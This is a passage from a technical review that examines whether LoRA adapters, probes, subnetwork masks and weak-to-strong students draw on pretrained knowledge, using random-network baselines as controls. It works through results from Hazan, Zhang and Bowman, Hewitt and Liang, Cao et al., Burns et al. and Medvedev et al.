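| 30M | 30 million | 3.757 | 4.681 | 0.92 |
| 300M | 315 million | 3.252 | 4.191 | 0.94 |
| 600M | 693 million | 3.185 | 4.058 | 0.87 |
| 900M | 1,212 million | 3.156 | 3.950 | 0.79 |

At the 900M scale, a loss of 3.950 is equivalent to choosing among about 52 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.156 to choosing among about 23. The random base therefore falls far short of full training on this task, and the summary figure of 96% to 100% does not apply here.

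Hazan and colleagues take the narrowing gap between adapters and full training, from 300M to 900M, as a sign that larger random networks would eventually catch up. The gap could also narrow because the fully trained models had too little data. Every run used 34,429 steps of 32 sequences with 128 tokens each, or about 141 million tokens. The preprint calls this budget compute-optimal, but the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would give the largest model 24 billion. The 900M model has nearly four times as many parameters as the 300M one, but its loss was only 0.10 lower under full training, compared with 0.24 lower with adapters. With more data, the large fully trained models might have had a bigger advantage.

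Other choices may have limited the adapters' performance. At the 300M scale and rank 32, changing the adapter scaling factor from α/r to α/√r cut perplexity on held-out text from 159.8 to 113.9. The losses in the table are training losses, and at four of the five scales they come from a single run.

### Counting the embeddings

Training all of the 3M model gives a loss of 5.007, while training roughly 3 million parameters as rank-8 adapters on the frozen 900M model gives 3.950. Hazan and colleagues call this comparison their central practical result, and conclude that a large random base makes each trained parameter more valuable.

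The budgets are not equal, because the 3.6 million parameters counted for the adapters leave out the token embeddings, which the method also trains. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the 900M model represents each with 1,664 numbers:

32,000 × 1,664 = 53.2 million

Adding the 3.6 million parameters inside the network gives about 56.9 million. This total is calculated from the preprint's tables, which do not list it. The reported file size supports it, since the seed, adapters and embeddings take up 109 MB at two bytes per number, whereas 3.6 million numbers would need only about 7 MB.

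With embeddings included, the adapted 900M model trained nearly twice as many parameters as the whole 30M model contains, yet its loss was worse (3.950 against 3.757). The original comparison is still unequal with embeddings excluded from both models, because the 3M model then has only 320,000 parameters, about one eleventh of the adapters' 3.6 million. The next larger model has 17.7 million. Since no fully trained model in the study has close to 3.6 million non-embedding parameters, the experiment doesn't show which approach is better when those counts are equal.

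A further control would be to train the embeddings of the random 900M model without adapters. Zhong and Andreas showed that a random transformer can learn a good deal through embedding training alone. Raising the rank from 1 to 8 lowered the loss from 4.160 to 3.950, so the adapters contributed, but these runs don't show how much of the remaining improvement came from the embeddings.

### Flowers and film reviews

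One experiment in the preprint appears to directly measure how much pretraining helps LoRA. Hazan and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 flower types, using 2,040 training images. The adapters reached 94.0% accuracy at rank 8 on a network pretrained on ImageNet, but 54.3% at rank 16 on a random network. Full fine-tuning reached 96.8%. They attribute the 40-point gap between the two adapter results to the attention and feedforward matrices learned in pretraining.

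This explanation contradicts the description of the method. According to that description, the experimenters also replaced those matrices with random noise in the pretrained network, keeping only its patch embedding, positional embeddings and normalization layers, which make up about 1% of the weights. If so, neither network contained learned versions of these matrices, so learned matrices cannot explain the gap.

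If the matrices stayed pretrained, the 94% is an ordinary LoRA result and the gap is close to a true pretraining advantage. The scores fit this reading better, though they are only indirect evidence of what the code did. Accuracy barely changed between rank 1 (94.5%) and rank 64 (94.9%), whereas on random bases elsewhere in the preprint, low ranks usually lowered accuracy by many points.

Training time is another possible cause. Hazan and colleagues report that going from 100 to 300 passes through the data raised the pretrained version's accuracy by 39 to 40 points, so it must have scored about 55% after 100 passes, almost the same as the random network. Their results table lists 300 passes for the whole experiment, but if the random network trained for only 100, training time could explain the entire gap. The experiment shows only that the version with some pretrained parts scored about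 40 points higher. It can't establish which parts were responsible, or that pretraining accounts for the whole difference.

The description of the film-review experiment, in which the model judges whether an IMDB review is positive, has a similar problem. The preprint lists the base as DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with six layers, but the setup it describes is a three-layer transformer of width 256 that uses DistilBERT's tokenizer. The base therefore appears to be a small untrained network that shares only a tokenizer with DistilBERT.

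Rank-8 adapters reached 85.1% on this task, and full training reached 85.7%. If the base was untrained, the adapter score is good for random weights, with only 49,681 parameters listed as trained. But it would not be evidence of what DistilBERT learned in pretraining, because neither score would come from a pretrained network.

### A random base that stayed near chance

LoRA on random weights does not always work. *3D Cell Morphology–Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (Yasuno, 2026) trained a randomly initialized 3D vision transformer to match microscope images of cells with written descriptions. With rank-8 adapters on the attention layers, the network's accuracy at identifying which of four cell structures an image showed stayed at chance (25%). Training all the weights raised accuracy to 48.6%.

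The failure was easy to miss because the training loss fell steadily, from 1.83 to 1.16. When Yasuno compared the network's outputs for eight different cells, they were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction). The outputs must still have carried some information, because each batch contained 12 pairs, and identical outputs for every image would have given a loss of at least ln 12, or about 2.48.

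Yasuno concludes that LoRA needs a pretrained base worth preserving, but the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show that this is not true in general. Hazan and colleagues adapted every convolution in their CIFAR-10 network. Yasuno adapted only attention, so the input layer and the layers that later reduce the image's resolution stayed frozen at random values. The adapters may have been unable to recover information lost in those layers.

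Full training was not reliable in this study either. It reached only 27% to 29% with smaller training sets. When Yasuno moved to eight structures and 8,000 cells, the outputs became nearly identical again, even though every weight in the image network was trainable. The study did not include a pretrained image network for comparison, so it cannot show how much pretraining would have helped.

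## Probing studies that compare pretrained and random networks

By 2018, researchers were using random networks as a control in probing studies, which test what language models encode. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. If the probe can distinguish nouns from verbs using these numbers, researchers often conclude that the network encodes parts of speech.

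The simplest probe is linear. It takes the vector h that the network computes for a word and gives every possible tag a score:

scores = Ah + b

A linear probe computes a score for each label as Ah + b, where h is the network's activation vector and A and b are learned, and predicts the label with the highest score. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds a hidden layer with ReLU, so it can also detect nonlinear patterns. Either kind resembles an adapter attached to the outside of the network. As with an adapter, its success may mean that the network encoded the answer or that the probe learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task.

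Probes are also used to look for latent knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. It trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and applied them to hard Bob questions. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful answers. As a baseline, the paper drew millions of random directions in the trained model's activations, some of which separated true from false reasonably well. That baseline randomizes the probe but keeps the trained network, so it doesn't measure what the network's training contributed.

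### Random networks that tag words

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared pretrained and random LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and over a million weights. The two tasks were part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and supertagging, with 1,327. Supertags describe how each word combines with its neighbours, and they almost determine the sentence's grammatical structure.

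The table gives accuracy for the first layer of a random LSTM and the better layer of a language model pretrained on 63 million sentences. The last column gives the accuracy of a lookup table that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Task | Probe data used | Random | Pretrained | Pretraining advantage | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 3.2 | 89.9% |
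| Part of speech | 10% | 90.5% | 96.1% | 5.6 | 88.6% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 | 81.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 7.7 | 71.6% |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 13.1 | 68.3% |
| Supertags | 1% | 60.9% | 83.9% | 23.0 | 62.3% |

A probe on a random LSTM tags parts of speech nearly as accurately as one on a pretrained LSTM when trained on all the labelled data, but does worse than the lookup table when trained on 1% of it. Zhang and Bowman argue that a random LSTM preserves the identity of a word and its neighbours, so a probe with enough labelled examples can memorize which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify which of about 1,000 words appeared a few positions away, and random networks did better than every pretrained one.

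Pretraining can even lower probing accuracy. Zhang and Bowman also pretrained LSTMs to copy their input sentence. After training on 63 million sentences, the best of these LSTMs reached 91.8% on part-of-speech tagging and 83.2% on supertagging when the probe was trained on all the available data, about 2 points below the random network on each task.

### Random sentence encoders

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested how much training improves sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. They built three random encoders. The simplest multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix and pools the results into one vector of 4,096 numbers. The other two are a random LSTM and an echo state network. They trained only a linear classifier on the sentence vectors for each of ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognizing what type of question a sentence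 asks.

InferSent, trained on labelled pairs of sentences, beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought, trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder. The second comparison is less fair because SkipThought used older word vectors.

All three random encoders used pretrained word vectors and randomized only the step that combines words into a sentence, so these small differences measure only what training that step added. Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power comes from the word vectors. Their results are consistent with this, but no comparison with random word vectors confirmed it.

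They also ran probing tasks. A probe on the random projection identified which of 1,000 words appeared in a sentence with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. Detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped was harder, with the best random encoder scoring 62.9%, InferSent 57.3% and SkipThought 69.4%, where guessing gives about 50%. The trained encoders had their largest leads mostly on tasks that required word order.

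Vector size also affects the score. In classifying question types, pooling the original 300-number word vectors scored 81.5%, the random projection to 4,096 numbers scored 88.8%, and InferSent, also with 4,096 numbers, scored 90.8%. If we compared InferSent only with the short vectors, we would attribute its 9.3-point advantage to training, even though the random projection gains 7.3 points over the same vectors. A larger vector gives the classifier more weights to train, so Wieting and Kiela recommend a random baseline of the same size as the trained encoder's vector.

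### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed changing the labels instead of the network. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, every distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it in all contexts. "Cat" might get tag 12 and "run" tag 3. Nothing in pretraining could have taught the network these assignments, so the probe has to memorize them one word at a time. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

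selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP could memorize the control task's arbitrary tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

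Most of that capacity was unnecessary for the real task. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left real accuracy at 97.2% but reduced control accuracy to 80.6%. Dropout, the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. In a second task, predicting each word's grammatical parent, the large MLP was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained LSTM, which received ELMo's pretrained word vectors as input. The table gives the linear probe's part-of-speech results, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

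| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On real tags, the second layer of ELMo beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points. Its score on random tags is lower, which indicates that individual words are harder to identify from this layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe on it must therefore rely on grammatical information that emerged in pretraining, even though the small gain on real tags suggests that pretraining the LSTM added almost nothing. Word identity alone is less useful for finding each word's parent, and on that task the advantage of pretraining was visible without any correction. The simplest probe scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

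*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because they always give a word the same tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution to a control task is therefore a pure lookup table, which is not true of real tagging. A probe that is bad at memorizing single words might still be good at learning a rule that uses context, and selectivity would not reveal this.

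*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper indicated that it was the most selective. Hewitt and Liang's results support the paper's criticism, because the same linear probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7% on random tags depending on which network it probed.

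Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

### What counts as zero

The disagreement about controls is partly about whether a random network is the right baseline. A random network has not learned any grammar, but its activations still carry a good deal of information about its input, including which words occur and, in recurrent networks, something about their order. If the activations were constant, and so carried no information, a probe could only give every word the same tag.

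A random network is the right comparison for judging what pretraining contributed to a probe's score, but the comparison is a poor measure of how much a network encodes. Pretraining may replace easily readable word identities with grammatical categories, and a probe with plenty of training data can do well with either. The two networks then score nearly the same even though they represent language very differently. Reducing the probe's training data helps distinguish them, because memorizing word combinations takes many more examples than reading a category the network already encodes. The same should apply to adapters on a random base that preserves the input.

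Some recent probes avoid the capacity problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) computes each probe as the difference between two average activations on a separate set of prompts, so there is no classifier to memorize the test task. It compares these probes with random directions and with probes made from shuffled labels, and accounts for how much each control's scores vary, because a random direction can do well by luck.

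### A mask as a probe

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, replaced the added classifier with a mask on the network. They reasoned that an MLP adds parameters that can learn the task, while a mask can only remove parts of the existing network. They judged a probe by whether it scored high on a pretrained network and low on a random one.

They probed the smaller version of BERT on tagging parts of speech, parsing (finding each word's grammatical parent and the relation between them), and finding the names of people, places and organizations. Each entry of the mask kept or deleted one neuron's incoming weights in a matrix. They trained the mask much as in the supermask experiments, with a penalty for each set of weights it kept. They also trained an output layer for each task.

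One random control randomized BERT's layers but kept its pretrained word embeddings, and the other randomized everything. Scores are accuracy for tagging parts of speech, labelled attachment score for parsing, and F1 for recognizing names, all out of 100.

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Random layers only | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
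| Part of speech | Full fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Parsing | Full fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| Names | Full fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

When the control network is fully random, pretraining raises the mask's score by 47 points in parsing and 57 in finding names, compared with 34 and 32 for the MLP. Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is better at finding what a model encodes and worse at learning the task itself. The first claim holds on all three tasks, but the second depends mostly on one result, the 30.8 for names. The mask did slightly better than the MLP on parts of speech with both random networks, and the two methods were within about a point of each other on every task when only the layers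 were randomized.

The two controls also show where the information is. For parts of speech, randomizing the layers lowered the mask's score by 6 points, and then randomizing the embeddings lowered it by another 16, so most of the advantage came from knowledge about individual words. In parsing, the layers accounted for 33 points and the embeddings for 14.

### Complexity in bits

Cao and colleagues then varied the size of each probe and plotted its accuracy on pretrained BERT against the number of bits needed to store it. BERT's layers contain 72 matrices of 768 × 768 weights. A mask that keeps or deletes whole matrices takes 72 bits, a mask over neurons takes 72 × 768 = 55,296, and a mask over single weights takes about 42 million. They shrank the MLP by lowering the rank of its matrices and counted each parameter as anywhere from 1 to 32 bits.

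The mask was more accurate at every size, even with each MLP parameter counted as only one bit. On part-of-speech tagging and parsing, it remained accurate at 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell steeply at around 20,000 bits.

The 72-bit figure understates the size of the adapter because it leaves out the trained output layer, which has thousands of real-valued weights. The comparison between the two probes is still fair because both use the same kind of output layer, but much of the accuracy at 72 bits could come from applying the output layer to BERT's final activations. The curves also cover only the pretrained network, so they don't show how the pretraining advantage changes with mask size.

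### Why this mask did poorly on random weights

The supermasks that did well on random networks selected individual weights, whereas the mask Cao and colleagues tested on random networks deleted whole neurons and had about 770 times fewer bits. Malach and colleagues showed that, in networks with one hidden layer, deleting neurons is much less powerful than deleting individual weights. Cao and colleagues report no random-network scores for masks over individual weights, so their results support neuron masks as probes but give little evidence about whether a finer mask would distinguish pretrained from random networks.

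The random BERT also had a fixed width, while the best supermasks came from networks widened to provide more weights to choose from. The training set was small, with about 12,500 sentences for part-of-speech tagging and parsing. Full training of the random network on the same data still reached 74.5 in parsing, so the data was sufficient to learn much of the task, but not by training only a mask.

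The penalty on the mask's size also affected the results. Raising it to 25 times its normal strength cut the score for names from 30.8 to 3.4 on the fully random network and from 87.9 to 72.3 on the pretrained one. At 125 times, the pretrained network fell to 50.7, below the 57.6 of the network with random layers and pretrained embeddings. The pretrained network's advantage over that control went from 20 points to −7, even though the knowledge stored in BERT was the same.

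The positions of the surviving weights provide evidence beyond accuracy. In pretrained BERT, these weights were concentrated in particular layers, which were lowest for part-of-speech tagging, higher for parsing and highest for named entity recognition. This order matches earlier probing work. In the random network, the surviving weights were spread evenly across layers. Subnetwork probing is still used, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

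### Algorithms found in random language models

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers use causal abstraction to try to avoid this problem. They change the activations and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that random networks can pass this test too.

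One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is Ana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. It then outputs the other name. The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the sentence about Ana and Ben, in which the second person gives.
2. Run it on another sentence, in which the first person gives.
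3. Use an invertible function, the alignment map, to convert both hidden states into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
4. Copy those coordinates from the second run into the first, undo the map, and let the network finish.
5. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer Ben.

The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. The experimenter trains the alignment map to raise this score while the network stays frozen, so the map is another trained part that might itself learn the task.

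Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored 100% on randomly initialized models of every size, although these models could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of pretraining, but the map's score was nearly perfect from the start. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on a small random network for a different task, which was to judge whether the vectors match in both of two pairs or in neither.

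They also prove that any algorithm can be aligned with any network under certain assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same hidden state, that every layer has, for each output, a hidden state that produces it, and that the network already solves the task. The random Pythia models don't meet the last assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain their scores. But the other two suggest how those scores could arise. Random transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct, so a flexible map can compute the right answer itself and choose a hidden state that produces it.

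Restricting the map to linear functions gave a more believable result. The linear score rose during pretraining roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to 100% only at the end. But that restriction assumes networks encode information linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

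Their paper also gives a strong reason not to read the 100% as a general failure of the method. The learned map scored poorly when the training and test sentences used different names. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names, much as probes on random LSTMs memorize particular words, and testing on new names revealed this without a random network.

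## A random-feature student that outperforms its weak teacher

The probes and adapters discussed so far mostly trained on correct labels, so they might have learned the task from their training data. That explanation seems less likely when a weaker model supplies the labels and the student still becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and attributed it to knowledge the student already had from pretraining. But a 2025 mathematical analysis found the same effect in networks with random features and no pretraining.

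### Labels from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues worked at OpenAI and wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had small models supervise large ones:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
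3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

They measured the student's success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A student that scores the same as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

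The students were base models from the GPT-4 family, and they outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language-understanding tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the share recovered (PGR) was usually about 10%. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, adding a loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

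Burns and colleagues expected a strong pretrained model to represent the relevant tasks well already, so the teacher would only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows". They mention earlier studies whose students started from random weights, but those students also had access to correct labels. Their own main experiments used only pretrained students, so the results don't show how much a student could gain without pretraining.

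### Two networks with random first layers

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, gave neither the teacher nor the student any pretrained features. Both are two-layer networks of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ φ(uᵢ · x)

Training changes only the output weights wᵢ and leaves the random vectors uᵢ fixed, as in the older work on random features. The teacher has few units and fits the correct answers as well as those units allow. The student has many more units, starts with output weights of zero, and trains only on the teacher's answers.

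Error here means the average squared difference from the correct answer, on a scale where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. For ReLU units, Medvedev and colleagues show that a wide enough student that stops training at the right time has an error of at most about

(teacher's error)^1.49

apart from constants and slowly growing factors. If we ignore those factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.03, and a teacher with an error of 0.01 can produce one with about 0.001. The student therefore removes a larger share of the error when the teacher is better. For linear networks, where φ leaves its input unchanged, the exponent is 2.

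The exponent of 1.49 depends on the unproven assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian variables with the same covariances. In simulations, Medvedev and colleagues fitted exponents of 1.85 and 2.03. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) has since derived an exponent of 2 for ReLU networks, also under a Gaussian assumption, and identifies conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher.

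### Why the student gets ahead

A wide random-feature network learns some patterns much faster than others. It typically fits gradual changes in the answer long before it fits rapid fluctuations. Any function can be split into components, each with a strength λ that determines how fast the student learns it. If the teacher's output contains an amount b of a component, then after training for a time t the student's output contains

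(1 − e^(−λt)) · b

At t = 5, the student has copied 99% of a component with λ = 1 but only 5% of one with λ = 0.01.

If a teacher fitted to the correct answers by least squares has an error of 0.1, the output that the student copies equals 0.9 times the correct answer plus a stray part that is uncorrelated with it. The missing tenth of the correct answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the stray part contributes the other 0.09. The stray part arises because the teacher's small number of random units cannot combine to form the correct function without adding something extra.

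The student benefits if the correct function lies in strong components and the stray part mostly in weak ones. The table shows an example with λ = 1 for the correct function and λ = 0.01 for the stray part.

| Training time | Teacher's correct part copied | Teacher's stray part copied | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
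| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 5, the student's error is about a ninth of the teacher's. A very wide student trained on correct answers would have close to zero error, so the PGR is about 0.89. By time 500, the student has also fit the teacher's mistakes, and almost all of the gain is gone.

The gain therefore depends on early stopping. Using correct answers to choose the stopping point would give the student information that the teacher's labels don't contain. Burns and colleagues call this cheating in their own setting. On the language tasks, they found that stopping at the best point according to correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the teacher's labels.

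Other ways of limiting what the student learns can also let it outperform its teacher. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), both networks train on finite samples with a penalty on large output weights. With a suitable penalty and no early stopping, the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as the data grows.

A student can also outperform its teacher when its first layer is trained rather than frozen. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional student that learns its own features from the labels of a simpler, linear teacher. When data are plentiful, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the improvement.

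### How large the gain can be

Even a student that ignored the stray part completely would still inherit the teacher's underestimate of the correct answer. With a teacher error of 0.1, that leaves an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a student in their setting cannot do much better than this, whenever it stops:

student's error ≥ ¾ · (teacher's error)²

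A teacher with an error of 0.1 therefore cannot produce a student with an error below 0.0075. If the ceiling's error is zero, the PGR can be at most 0.925 with this teacher and 0.625 with a teacher whose error is 0.5.

The limit does not apply to a student with a pretrained output layer, because the student may start with information about the task that its teacher lacks. In this model, an error below the limit would therefore be evidence of prior knowledge, but outperforming the teacher alone is not.

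We can't apply the limit to language models, because Burns and colleagues computed PGR for those models from accuracy rather than squared error. Still, a student with purely random features can recover most of the gap, so a PGR of nearly 80% doesn't by itself show that a student used knowledge from pretraining.

### How language models differ

The random-feature student has an easy task in some respects, because the components it learns fastest contain the correct function, while the teacher's errors lie mostly in components the student learns slowly. When the teacher is a language model, its errors may instead follow a simple rule, such as judging a film review by one conspicuous word, and a student could learn that rule quickly. Burns and colleagues raise this concern, and their initial tests of different kinds of error suggest that students gain more when the teacher's errors are harder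 to imitate, as the random-feature account would predict.

Larger students also agreed less with their teachers' mistakes, although a larger model has more capacity to copy them. One explanation is that larger models have more knowledge of the task, which makes them less likely to learn wrong labels. Another is that the mistakes are hard to fit in a short training run, which could happen even if the student had no knowledge of the task.

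Their prompting experiment is better evidence of existing knowledge. On seven language tasks, they prompted models with five correctly labelled examples, without fine-tuning. The smaller models did poorly, but on many of the tasks the largest were competitive with models fine-tuned on correct labels. Five examples are unlikely to teach a whole task, so the largest models probably had most of the skill already. This evidence comes from the prompting scores and doesn't depend on any student outperforming its teacher.

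Burns and colleagues add that pretraining text contains much human work on tasks like these, which may make the students' skills unusually easy to elicit. They raise this "pretraining leakage" as a reason why future systems with superhuman skills might be harder to supervise, but it is also a further reason to expect that existing knowledge contributed to their results.

### When a random start fails

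The opposing theoretical case comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the correct answer depends on the input x only through one direction v:

y = f(v · x)

The student has to find the direction v. In d dimensions, a random direction has an overlap with v of roughly 1/√d, or about 0.01 when d = 10,000 (an overlap of 1 means the same direction). Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for certain hard functions f, training from a random direction makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. These functions are hard because they have no overall linear or quadratic trend to guide the student. The theorem assumes that the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

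The paper represents pretraining as a step that finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, and assumes this direction is already close to v. Training on weak labels then keeps the student close to v. The theorem bounds the student's final distance from v but does not prove that the student ends up closer to v than its teacher. In the simulations, a student that started with an overlap of 0.1 never outperformed its teacher, while those that started at 0.7 or more did so quickly. With long training, even the successful students drifted back toward the teacher's level.

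These results are compatible with the random-feature theorem because the two analyses assume different tasks. A function such as ReLU has a linear trend, so it is not hard in the sense the failure theorem requires. Yao and colleagues accept that students can outperform teachers without pretraining in some theoretical settings, and their claim that pretraining is necessary covers only large language models.

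*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows in theory how elicitation could work in a two-layer student with pretrained features. Weak labels strengthen the feature that the task needs and leave the student's knowledge of other tasks largely intact. The student outperforms its specialized teacher partly because it retains those other skills, which the teacher never had. The analysis assumes that the student has relevant knowledge from pretraining, so it can't establish whether a particular language model has any.

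### Students from different stages of pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models. The students were 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the teachers were models of about a billion parameters. The tasks were to predict which of two chatbot replies is more helpful or more harmless. Each student trained only a linear output layer on top of the frozen network, for one pass through the weak labels.

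Students from the earliest pretraining checkpoints failed to outperform their teachers. Students from later checkpoints succeeded, and their accuracy rose as pretraining continued, then levelled off with some fluctuation. For Pythia, the failures included about the first 15 public checkpoints, starting with the untrained network. These cover only about the first 3% of pretraining because the early checkpoints are closely spaced.

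This is close to a random-initialization control, because the earliest students are untrained or barely trained. It is good evidence that pretraining matters for these tasks. It also shows that the random-feature result does not hold for every student with a frozen base and a trained output layer.

But this comparison puts the random student at a greater disadvantage than the theorem does, where neither network has pretrained features and the student is far wider than the teacher. Here the teacher was a pretrained language model, and the output layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia receives only twice as many features as that of the one-billion-parameter version. An untrained student may have failed because its teacher had much better features. Pairing an untrained teacher with a much wider untrained student would test the theorem more closely.

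The experiment also doesn't establish which part of pretraining helps. Yao and colleagues trained linear probes on the same saved models and found that probe accuracy closely tracked the students' accuracy, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task. They take this as a sign that students can outperform their teachers once the relevant concept is easy to read from the network's activations. But the two accuracies should closely match anyway, because the student is also a linear classifier on a frozen network and differs from a probe mainly in where its labels come from. The correlation is consistent with latent knowledge of what makes a reply harmless, but general-purpose language features that help with many classification tasks could also produce it.

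## Eliciting language-model skills with very few parameters

Most of the adapters discussed so far were large enough to have learned their tasks from the training data, but an adapter with 100 parameters is much less likely to have done so. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of a language model can recover up to half of the gap between its pretrained score and its score after full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. These results are the strongest recent evidence for interpreting an adapter's success as elicitation.

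### Ten to a hundred parameters

The share of the gap recovered is the same measure as the performance gap recovered (PGR) that Burns and colleagues used. Here the pretrained model replaces the teacher, the adapted model replaces the student, and full fine-tuning is the ceiling.

A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the share recovered as a function of the number of trained parameters. As a hypothetical example, if such a curve, drawn against the logarithm of the parameter count, passed through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The logistic fit held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes, and also for reasoning models.

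These percentages compare versions of the same pretrained model, so they don't show what 100 parameters could do in a randomly initialized one. An adapter can also close part of a gap without drawing on any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model scores 0% on a four-option multiple-choice test because it never answers with a single letter, and full fine-tuning raises its score to 50%. An adapter that makes the model always answer "A" would raise the score to about 25%, recovering half the gap, and a random network could learn to do the same.

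### What 1,600 bits can hold

The usual argument for elicitation is that a small number of parameters can store only a little information. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. If a task requires more task-specific information than that, the frozen weights must supply the rest.

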